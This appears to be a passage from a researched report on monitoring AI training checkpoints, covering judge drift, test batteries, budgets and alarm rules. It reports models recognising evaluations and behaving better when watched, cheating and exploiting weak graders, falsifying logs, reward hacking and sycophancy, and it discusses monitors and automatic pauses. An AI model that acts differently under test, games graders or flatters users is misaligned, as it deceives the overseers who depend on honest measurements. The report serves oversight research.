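Li's solution is a fixed set of *anchor items*, which are answers that humans have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals, and a monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. Because the anchor answers never change, the gap can shift when the judge changes but not when the product gets worse. For each scoring criterion, Li ran one e-process to detect a more lenient judge and another to detect a harsher one.

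A separate monitor checks for drops in the quality of the product's answers. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product has changed. If the anchors raise an alarm before this monitor does, or within a set number of items after it (the *guard window*), the verdict is that the judge has changed.

Li tried this on two datasets, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after the first 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times. In one condition, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge and gave scores up to about 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the original judge got a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores for the answers by 0.04 to 0.15 and all scores for the summaries by 0.10 to 0.23.

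The ordinary test mentioned earlier is the usual industry method, a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged answer streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams. When there was a change, it raised an alarm too early in 16 of the 60 answer streams and 10 of the 60 summary streams. The e-processes raised false alarms on about 3% of streams. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley rule, with limits set on 60 separate streams. It raised false alarms on only 8% of the answer streams and 3% of the summary streams, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of them, respectively.

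How often the e-processes caught the lenient judge depended on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored one:

| Anchors | Frequency | Detected, answers | Median delay | Detected, summaries | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 7% | 660 items | 7% | 810 items |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 62% | 652 items | 38% | 516 items |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 100% | 498 items | 83% | 555 items |

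The table includes delays only for streams where the alarm sounded, and each stream ended 900 items after the change, so it understates the delays for small budgets. The trade-off is clearer with the strict prompt. With 200 anchors, scoring one anchor every 5 items instead of every 20 cut the delay from 830 items to 430 for answers and from 640 to 202 for summaries.

Anchors that are slow to detect a change in the judge also lead to wrong verdicts. A harsh judge lowers the product's scores, so the quality monitor may raise an alarm long before the anchors do. With 50 anchors scored every 20 items, Li's rule wrongly attributed an artificial fall of 0.25 in the judge's scores to the product in 48 of 60 answer streams and 58 of 60 summary streams. With 200 anchors scored every 5 items, it made this error in no answer streams and 5 summary streams. For the real strict prompt, lengthening the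 guard window from 50 items to 300 cut the wrong verdicts from 29 to 10 out of 120 for answers and from 5 to none for summaries, but a longer window also means a longer wait before attributing a change to the product.

The zero wrong verdicts for the lenient judge are less impressive, as Li acknowledges. The quality monitor looked only for falls in scores, and a lenient judge raises them. Leniency still needs detecting because it can hide a real decline. When the product and the judge change together, the rule attributes the change to the judge, and the developer has to repeat the test with a corrected judge to find out whether the product changed. The anchors may also fail to reveal a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

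A developer testing checkpoints has an easier job than Li, who studied finished products. The developer can save a copy of an open judge and use it for the whole run. If the developer has to use a judge that might change, it can have all 200 anchors scored at every checkpoint. If the judge's scores for individual anchors change by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change has a standard error of 0.014, so a shift of 0.05 would be clear at the first checkpoint after it occurred.

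During training, the model's answers may become longer and more polished, and an unchanged judge may score that style too generously. Fixed anchors taken from early checkpoints can't detect this problem because they contain no such answers. Humans therefore need to score some answers from each phase of training to check that the judge is as accurate on the new ones as on the old.

### Models that recognise tests

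A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and its ability to recognise tests can grow during training. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If a model recognises the test in a share r of attempts, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the attempts where it recognises the test and 20% of the others, and neither rate changes. If r, the share of attempts where it recognises the test, rises from 2% to 40% during training, measured misbehaviour falls from 19.7% to 14%. The developer would see an improvement, even though the model would misbehave just as often as before when it didn't recognise a test.

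o3 recognized alignment tests more often as its training progressed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the model's capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. A broader behavior, reasoning about graders and oversight that the task doesn't mention, became more common on both kinds of test.

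This growth did not produce a false improvement during that run, since misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common. But between the end of the capabilities run and release, misaligned actions in a test about falsifying logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had just stopped writing such reasoning down.

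Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In November, OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A score could therefore rise during training just because the model gets better at guessing what the testers want.

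Other experiments found that a simple cue was enough. *WARP* tested six models on attacks hidden in web content, and on one benchmark, an explicit cue that this was an evaluation lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 points. An unrelated sentence of the same length did not. The pseudonymous writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed a line at the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

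| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks better by 23 points without the line and by 46 with it, so the apparent progress doubles when the test is easier to recognise. peralice's line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain statement did not. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But on peralice's wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, even though elsewhere it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

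### Measuring recognition alongside the score

The simplest measure is how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. A developer can calculate this from attempts already run and plot it under the misbehaviour score. Counting keywords isn't enough, because the model's wording can change during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and they needed extensive manual reading to notice. A keyword list from early in the run would have missed much of this increase.

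Models can also recognize a test and act on that without writing it down. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, describes how researchers found this in Claude Mythos by examining its internal signals. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models and found that most almost never mentioned a test. A low count of such mentions therefore can't rule out that a model recognized the test.

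Asking the model directly whether a transcript is an evaluation gives much higher figures. In *WARP*, the models classified over half the transcripts from every benchmark as evaluations. The question itself may make the model more likely to say yes, so the developer should also ask it about real tasks. If a model labels 60% of tests and 50% of real tasks as evaluations, it can barely tell them apart.

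Anthropic has an investigator review each transcript from its automated audits with interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals, and a judge scores how far recognition of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts with a high score as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the misbehaviour score. Training also alters the activations that internal measures depend on, so these measures can drift too, and a developer has to recheck them at later checkpoints.

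To measure how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, the developer has to vary how recognisable the test is. At each checkpoint, it can run every task once with a line that reveals the test and once with a neutral line of the same length. A growing gap between the scores is a warning that the model has begun to behave differently when it recognises a test. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may already recognise the version with the neutral line.

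Researchers can avoid that problem by removing the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that removed reasoning about being tested from a model's written thoughts, after which its covert behaviour increased. Researchers can also suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, but they need to know which kind of recognition they are suppressing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it interpreted a request as a test of its abilities than when it interpreted it as a test of its limits. If training shifts the model from one interpretation to the other, compliance could change a lot while the overall recognition rate stays the same.

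The most direct check is how the model behaves in real use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public chat data to complement hand-written prompts, which models may recognise. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes simulated deployment among its methods. An intermediate checkpoint has no users, so a developer would have to replay earlier conversations and let the checkpoint write the next reply. Those conversations rarely offer a chance to do serious harm, and the earlier replies in them come from a different model. Developers can therefore use them to check for everyday faults, such as false reports of success, but still need artificial tests for rare and dangerous behaviour.

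## Running a test battery at regular intervals

A score curve is useful only if the developer runs the same tests under the same conditions on every checkpoint. A training run can have dozens of checkpoints, so the developer needs software that tests them automatically and records how it ran each test.

### From saved checkpoint to recorded score

In a checkpoint of a 375-billion-parameter model like the K2 Team's, the parameters alone take up 750 gigabytes at two bytes each. Copying them to other machines at 2 gigabytes a second takes about six minutes. Ettinger and colleagues' software writes Olmo 3's checkpoints in the background so that training can continue in the meantime. But the testing machines might then start to read a file before it is complete. To prevent this, the training software can end each file with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the testing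 machines can ignore any file that doesn't match its code.

A run that goes back to an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 Team's did, can produce two different checkpoints with the same step number. Each checkpoint's label should therefore also include its checksum and the checkpoint that training resumed from.

Separate machines then load the checkpoint, usually after converting it from the training software's format. A mistake at this step, such as using the wrong tokenizer, can lower every score without causing an error message. The developer can catch most such mistakes by computing the loss on a short text before and after conversion, since the two values should be almost identical. Quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely, reduces the computing power and memory needed for testing but can change the model's behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah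 and colleagues, 2026) lists quantization among the changes that can alter a hosted model while its name stays the same.

Some attempts crash during testing. If the true score is 60% and 5% of attempts crash at random, counting the crashes as failures gives 57%. Leaving them out can also bias the score, because long attempts crash more often and tend to be on harder tasks. Rerunning the crashed attempts is better. Limits on answer length cause a similar problem. If training makes answers longer, and the share that hits the limit rises from 2% to 15%, the score could fall by up to 13 points even though the model is no worse at the problems.

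Scoring also introduces errors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to leave 35 of 169 models out of one analysis because a judge had failed to score at least one answer. A grader can also mark a good answer as wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but failed the test as written. An error like this could make a score curve fall just as the model became more capable.

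Developers can correct such errors later if they keep every answer. In a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says better checks flagged 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find information on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

| What to record | Problem it can reveal |
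|---|---|
| Checksum, step and parent checkpoint | A mix-up after a restart |
| Numerical precision and the software that runs the model | Different behaviour from the same parameters |
| Versions of the questions, prompts, tools and test code | An edited test |
| Temperature, length limit and number of attempts | Different sampling conditions |
| Judge version and its prompt | Stricter or more lenient scoring |
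| Every answer and its score | A grading error that someone finds later |
| Crashes, cut-off answers and missing scores | A technical cause for a fall |

Before comparing the score with its baseline, the software should check that these records match and warn the developer if they don't. Anthropic advises developers to avoid even small changes to prompts or format, average several attempts, and release enough information for a third party to reproduce the results.

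For one checkpoint, copying and loading might take 20 minutes, waiting for available machines two hours, testing three hours and scoring one hour. The results would arrive more than six hours after the checkpoint was saved, which adds to the detection delay. More machines would shorten the wait, but not the testing time if a single agent task takes three hours. Early results can mislead because the tasks that finish first are often the easiest. The developer can compare them fairly only with the previous checkpoint's results on the same tasks.

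### Three layers of tests

Running every test on every checkpoint would be too expensive, so developers can divide the battery into layers. The first layer has cheap automatic tests for every checkpoint, such as loss on a fixed text, short factual questions and requests that the model should refuse.

These tests should measure different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so running both at every checkpoint adds little. A third benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, gives a higher score for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the other two tended to do worse on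 it. An average of the three could rise when a checkpoint starts refusing almost everything, so a developer should plot each score separately.

The second layer is a fuller set of questions, which the model answers several times each. Developers run it less often than the first layer, or after an unusual result in that layer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the model's abilities seem close to an area of concern.

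The third layer is for milestones, such as the end of a training phase. It includes long agent tasks and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm. It can also include threat simulations, in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack with and without the model's help. These tests take much longer but give more realistic evidence of risk.

The milestone tests also need their own fixed dates, because the first layer can warn only about abilities it measures. The Forum notes that a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, may need a separate assessment even if the model does worse on ordinary benchmarks.

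As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex tests with several turns. With scores near 50%, one attempt per item and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, a 1,000-item test can reliably detect a change of about 4.4 points, and a 100-item test a change of about 14 points. Milestone tests with 100 items are therefore better for showing whether a model can do something dangerous than for tracking small changes.

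### A testing budget

The number of tokens that the tests require is

checkpoints × questions × attempts per question × tokens per attempt.

The invented budget below covers a run with 100 checkpoints. It assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, and generates 1,000 tokens a second across all simultaneous attempts. A million tokens then cost about $0.56.

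| Layer | Checkpoints | Questions or tasks | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 500 | 100 million | $56 |
| Fuller set | 20 | 5,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 800 million | $444 |
| Agent tasks | 5 | 200 | 5 | 200,000 | 1 billion | $556 |

The total is about $1,060. Running all three layers at all 100 checkpoints would cost about $13,400, and agent tasks would account for 83% of it. One agent attempt uses as many tokens as 400 quick answers.

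The table also leaves out the tokens an agent reads. If an agent works for 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, it writes or receives 200,000 tokens in total. But it also rereads all the earlier tokens at every turn, which adds up to 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99), or 9.9 million tokens of reading. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples that figure. Software can avoid most of the repeated work by storing earlier calculations, but this uses memory, so each chip can handle fewer attempts at once.

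A large frontier model might generate a tenth as many tokens per chip, which would raise every compute cost tenfold. Even then, people could easily cost more than chips. Ten experts red-teaming for ten working days at $1,000 a day each would cost $100,000 for one milestone.

Waiting for test results can also be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues ran four versions of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. If all 1,024 chips had been idle for those 12 hours, the delay would have cost about $25,000. Some were presumably busy, but the possible cost is still a good reason to test alongside training where possible. The team also reports that checkpoint evaluation takes a larger share of the computing power after pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

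### How the Olmo 3 team chose its tests

The Olmo 3 team's battery for base models, OlmoBaseEval, contains 43 tasks, more than four times as many as the team used for OLMo 2. The team used it mainly to help choose training data, often by comparing small models.

The team grouped tasks that measure similar abilities, using 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 outside models. Software put two tasks in the same group if they ranked the models in similar order. The team then moved a few tasks by hand, which left six groups, including mathematics, code and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They also made two versions of the battery. The easy version measures, in bits per byte, how well a small model predicts the correct answers, because small models often score no better than chance on ordinary tests. The main version was for midtraining and the final pretraining run.

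They then looked for tests too noisy to guide decisions. For each benchmark, they calculated the signal-to-noise ratio (differences between models relative to movement between checkpoints), using the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and 10 outside models trained with similar compute. This led to several changes:

- The team had been using subsets of 1,000 questions, and switched to full tests where they were available.
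- It removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that swings from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" drops from 60% to 40% without forgetting anything.
- It kept CruxEval, which asks models to predict the input or output of a short program, but left it out of the average for code.
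- For some code tests, it had the model make more attempts at each problem.

The decision about CruxEval came from a second analysis, on checkpoints from five preliminary runs. One noisy test can make an average much noisier. If nine tests each have independent noise of 0.5 points and a tenth has 5 points, the average of all ten has noise of 0.52 points, compared with 0.17 points without the tenth.

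For safety testing, the treatment of CruxEval is the better example to follow. A noisy test may be the only one that covers a particular danger, so giving it a separate curve and a wider noise allowance makes more sense than dropping it.

### Choosing questions adaptively

Full tests are steadier but cost more. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, reduce the number of questions by choosing different ones for each checkpoint. Their method uses the two-parameter model from item response theory:

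1. Estimate every question's difficulty b and discrimination a from existing models' results. The team used 102 models from a public leaderboard.
2. Give each checkpoint the same first question and estimate its ability θ from the answer.
3. Choose the unused question with the most information at that ability, a²P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of a correct answer. Update θ and repeat.
4. Stop after a fixed number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

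Early checkpoints therefore get easier questions than later ones. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks and six pretraining runs, each with 61 to 94 checkpoints. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of a score's changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided the total by the score's net change over the run, so a perfectly steady rise gives about 1.

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions | Adaptive questions |
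|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions gave scores about as steady as 500 random ones. They also predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark nearly as well, with an average error of 10.1 places compared with 9.1 for the random questions. Converting the results of 500 random questions into ability estimates did not reduce the noise, so the steadiness came from the choice of questions.

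The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. When the team let the test stop automatically, one run needed around 20 questions per checkpoint at the start and more than 80 midway through.

The method also has drawbacks. It can't rank the hardest questions by difficulty if none of the original models could answer them, so it becomes less useful as a new model surpasses the old ones. The developer must then refit the question parameters and recalculate the earlier scores. Neighbouring checkpoints may also receive different questions, which makes it harder to see which answers changed. And because each question depends on the previous answer, the developer can't run them all at once.

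Hofmann and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tried to put all six benchmarks on one scale. The model Amber became less truthful during pretraining, but its estimated ability rose because the combined scale gave more weight to the truthfulness questions that followed the general trend. They therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark.

### Shorter safety tests

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the adaptive method to six safety benchmarks. They looked for the number of questions the short test needed to rank models almost as the full test did (a rank correlation of 0.90).

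| Benchmark | Full test | Adaptive questions needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 94% |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96%, but random questions did as well |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | Random questions needed only about 556 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar savings. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave score estimates with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. But with 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of their eight benchmarks. They suggest using short tests to monitor individual checkpoints.

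Detecting a small change in one model takes much more precision than ranking dozens of very different models, which is what they tested. Their fixed 25-question test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 5 points. Some of that error would cancel between neighbouring checkpoints, but such a test could still easily miss a fault whose rate rose from 6% to 10%.

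Both teams also removed questions on which all or nearly all models gave the same result, since these don't help rank the models. Like choosing tests by signal-to-noise ratio, this removes requests that every existing model refuses. A developer monitoring a training run needs to keep those requests, and including a few hundred in the quick layer would take little extra compute.

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed subset over adaptive selection when comparability matters, as it does in repeated testing. Their fixed subsets needed 80% to 99.8% fewer questions on the benchmarks where the method worked, which again excludes HarmBench. They advise against calibrating a subset this way for one-off tests. Calibration on AIR-Bench used 82 models' answers to 5,694 questions, or about 467,000 answers. If nobody had already collected those answers, a developer would have to test about 82 checkpoints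 before the subset saved as many answers as the calibration used. Their results also cover only single-turn tests, so they don't show how to shorten the agent tasks that take up most of the budget.

The fitted model can also flag improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious on only some questions, and this check caught at least 80% of those runs, but it also flagged 10% of normal models. If the rate were the same for checkpoints, a training run with 40 of them would produce about four false alarms.

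### Overfitting to the battery

A developer can overfit to a battery without training on any of its questions, by using its scores to guide development. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that such tests inform decisions such as what the next round of safety training should focus on. Each time a developer keeps the version with the best score, it partly selects for luck on those particular questions.

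Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the top scorer will land about 2.8 points above its true level. Asking the same questions again will expose the part of this luck that came from sampling the answers, but not any advantage specific to those questions. If the developer builds each new version on the previous top scorer, such advantages can accumulate.

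The remedy is to reserve some tests as a *held-out battery*, which must play no part in development decisions. The Olmo 3 team reserved four benchmarks, each for an ability it was trying to improve, and did not run Olmo 3 on them before release. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter base model's lead over other models, in points, on the development and held-out tests. Negative numbers mean Olmo 3 scored lower.

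| Compared with | Mathematics, development | Mathematics, held-out | Code, development | Code, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | +8.0 | +7.6 | +19.2 | +13.6 |
| Marin 32B | +12.6 | +2.9 | +8.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −2.8 | −11.1 | −8.6 | −18.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.9 | +4.1 |

Most of the improvement over OLMo 2 also appears on the held-out tests, so it was not just overfitting. Olmo 3 does relatively worse on the held-out tests against Marin and Qwen, but relatively better against Gemma. The development and held-out tests differ in content and difficulty, so these gaps can't give a precise estimate of overfitting. To get one, a developer would need to randomly split one pool of questions into a development set and a held-out set.

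Even then, the held-out set has to be fairly large. With 1,000 questions in each set and the same assumptions as before, the developer could reliably detect overfitting only if the score had risen about 6 points more on the development set than on the held-out set.

A held-out battery becomes less reliable as an independent check if a developer sees a poor result, changes the training and tests again, because the battery has then started to guide development. The developer should decide in advance when to use it, record every use, and keep a second, unused battery for testing after a failure. The developer can then study the failed questions and move them to the development battery.

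Sealed questions can also end up in the training data by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to a mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores were still meaningful because they came from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

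Keeping test questions secret conflicts with the advice to release enough information for others to reproduce a result. A developer can publish the test code and some sample questions immediately, let an outside organisation run the secret questions, and publish the rest once it stops using them.

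## What developers do when an alarm sounds

In the invented run, the share of false reports rose from 7% to 19% between steps 2,500 and 3,000. A developer can respond to such an alarm in six ways, and often combines several.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | The score may be a chance result or a technical fault | It takes time, and training may continue meanwhile |
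| Pause the run | The model could do damage during training, or further training may be wasted | Chips stand idle |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The change is recent | The fault may come back |
| Fix the data or reward | The developer has found the cause | A wrong diagnosis leaves the fault in place |
| Add corrective training | The cause is unknown or spread through the data | The model may learn to hide the fault from the test |
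| Continue, with a recorded reason | The fault is harmless or a later phase should remove it | The reason may be wrong |

Developers usually retest first. Suppose a run produces one false alarm and one real one on average, each with a score more than 3 standard deviations above the forecast. The developer collects new answers from the same checkpoint and confirms the alarm if the new score is more than 2 standard deviations above the forecast. If all the noise comes from answer sampling, a false alarm passes this retest 2.3% of the time, and a real jump of 4 standard deviations passes 98% of the time. Retesting therefore raises the share of alarms that are real from half to 98%. It can't expose checkpoint noise, because it uses the same parameters, so the developer should also test a neighbouring checkpoint.

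Pausing training for one retest causes little delay, since six hours is about 0.4% of a 56-day run like Olmo 3's. But if a badly set alarm went off falsely 40 times, the pauses would add up to ten days.

A developer who returns to step 2,500 usually has to change the data or reward as well, or the fault will probably come back. If a grader rewards hacking, Apollo Research says the developer can either fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint before the hacking began, or keep the current checkpoint and add training data meant to overwrite the behaviour. Restarting discards some training, but the resulting model has never been rewarded for that hack.

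Neither method fixes what the faulty checkpoint has already produced. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models, so a fault can spread before anyone notices it. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model and remove their effects.

### Writing the rule in advance

A developer who decides what to do only after an alarm can keep retesting until the result looks good. If a faulty checkpoint has a 20% chance of passing each retest, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent retests. By the time an alarm sounds, the team may also have a release date to meet, which makes a harmless explanation more attractive. Developers therefore need to decide before the run how many retests to do and how to combine the results.

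For the invented run, a written rule might look like this:

- **Trigger:** a score more than 6 points above the average of the first six.
- **Retest:** one retest with 800 new answers, whose result stands.
- **Default:** the software pauses the run after eight hours unless someone has shown that the alarm is false.
- **Authority:** someone outside the training team decides whether to resume.
- **Condition for resuming:** the team has found a cause, and the rate is back below 10% on tasks that it did not use to develop the fix.

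The last item sets a standard to meet instead of a length of time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for the same approach when discussing one of OpenAI's pauses. She said a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard, not a fixed delay.

Writing rules early is normal in safety engineering. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety assurance begins at the start of development and continues until the system is retired. AI companies already do some of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that their policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. At Google DeepMind, for example, governance councils review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according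 to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. A council can sensibly decide whether to accept a dangerous capability, but someone else has to decide how to respond to a sudden change during a training run, which may happen at night or on a weekend.

A rule written before the run can turn out to be wrong, as the K2 Team's loss thresholds did when the data mix changed. The developer should be able to revise the rule, but should write down the reason and preferably make the change before seeing the scores it will apply to.

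### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published its guidelines for *safety cases* in frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI applies the idea to training through the documentation requirement for reinforcement-learning runs mentioned earlier. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power.

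According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require documentation for starting a training run as well as for continuing one. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. For instance, developers should use AI agents to find and repair flawed training environments, and keep tamper-proof records of everything the model does in training and evaluation.

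The review works as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
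4. If a high-priority alert goes unacknowledged past its deadline, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run immediately.

Individual vetoes make it much easier to stop a run than a majority vote would. If each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one of them will spot it 88% of the time, while a majority will do so only 50% of the time. Vetoes also cause more unnecessary stops. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe runs, vetoes block 14% of them, compared with under 1% for a majority vote. In practice the reviewers are not independent, since they read the same documents and work for the same company. The dissent report helps with the problem of shared documents but not with that of a shared employer.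 OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The automatic pause keeps training from continuing just because nobody was watching, but acknowledging an alert is enough to prevent the pause. In August, OpenAI described a stricter rule for its own monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

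Both rules mainly concern what the model does during training, such as trying to reach a forbidden network. It is less clear how they would apply to a jump in a test score. The jump in false reports might undermine an argument in the safety case, but only if the training team had written down in advance which scores the argument depends on.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also look for the cause of a serious incident by removing suspected ingredients from training or by resampling the model's behaviour. Staff can request the raw transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI would publish the findings afterwards and notify affected third parties as soon as possible. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

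In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models being monitored. OpenAI took these measures in response to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. They show that it will interrupt training over security, but not that it would do so over a change in a propensity score.

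In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

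Those 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false positive. If those times still apply, a model could keep going for about an hour. When a test battery takes six hours to produce a score, the time needed to stop the run adds little to the delay.

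Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases will stop dangerous models. He criticises a scheme in which companies must convince outside auditors before deployment. One of his objections is that blocking deployment may come too late. Requiring a safety case for training would largely avoid that problem, but his other main objection applies to both schemes. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on judgement. If the case is built on repeated tests, it can be no more reliable than those tests. Reviewers will also be under heavy pressure to continue, probably more so when they work for the developer.

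### When the battery has no test for the fault

A rule for responding to alarms can't help if developers don't measure the behaviour that should trigger it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's own review, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update based on the positive results.

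Among other changes, that update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A developer who adds a reward should therefore ask what else it might encourage, and add a test for that before training starts. The testers' unease was also evidence, although it was not a numerical score. A written rule could treat such a concern as an alarm that someone must investigate before release.

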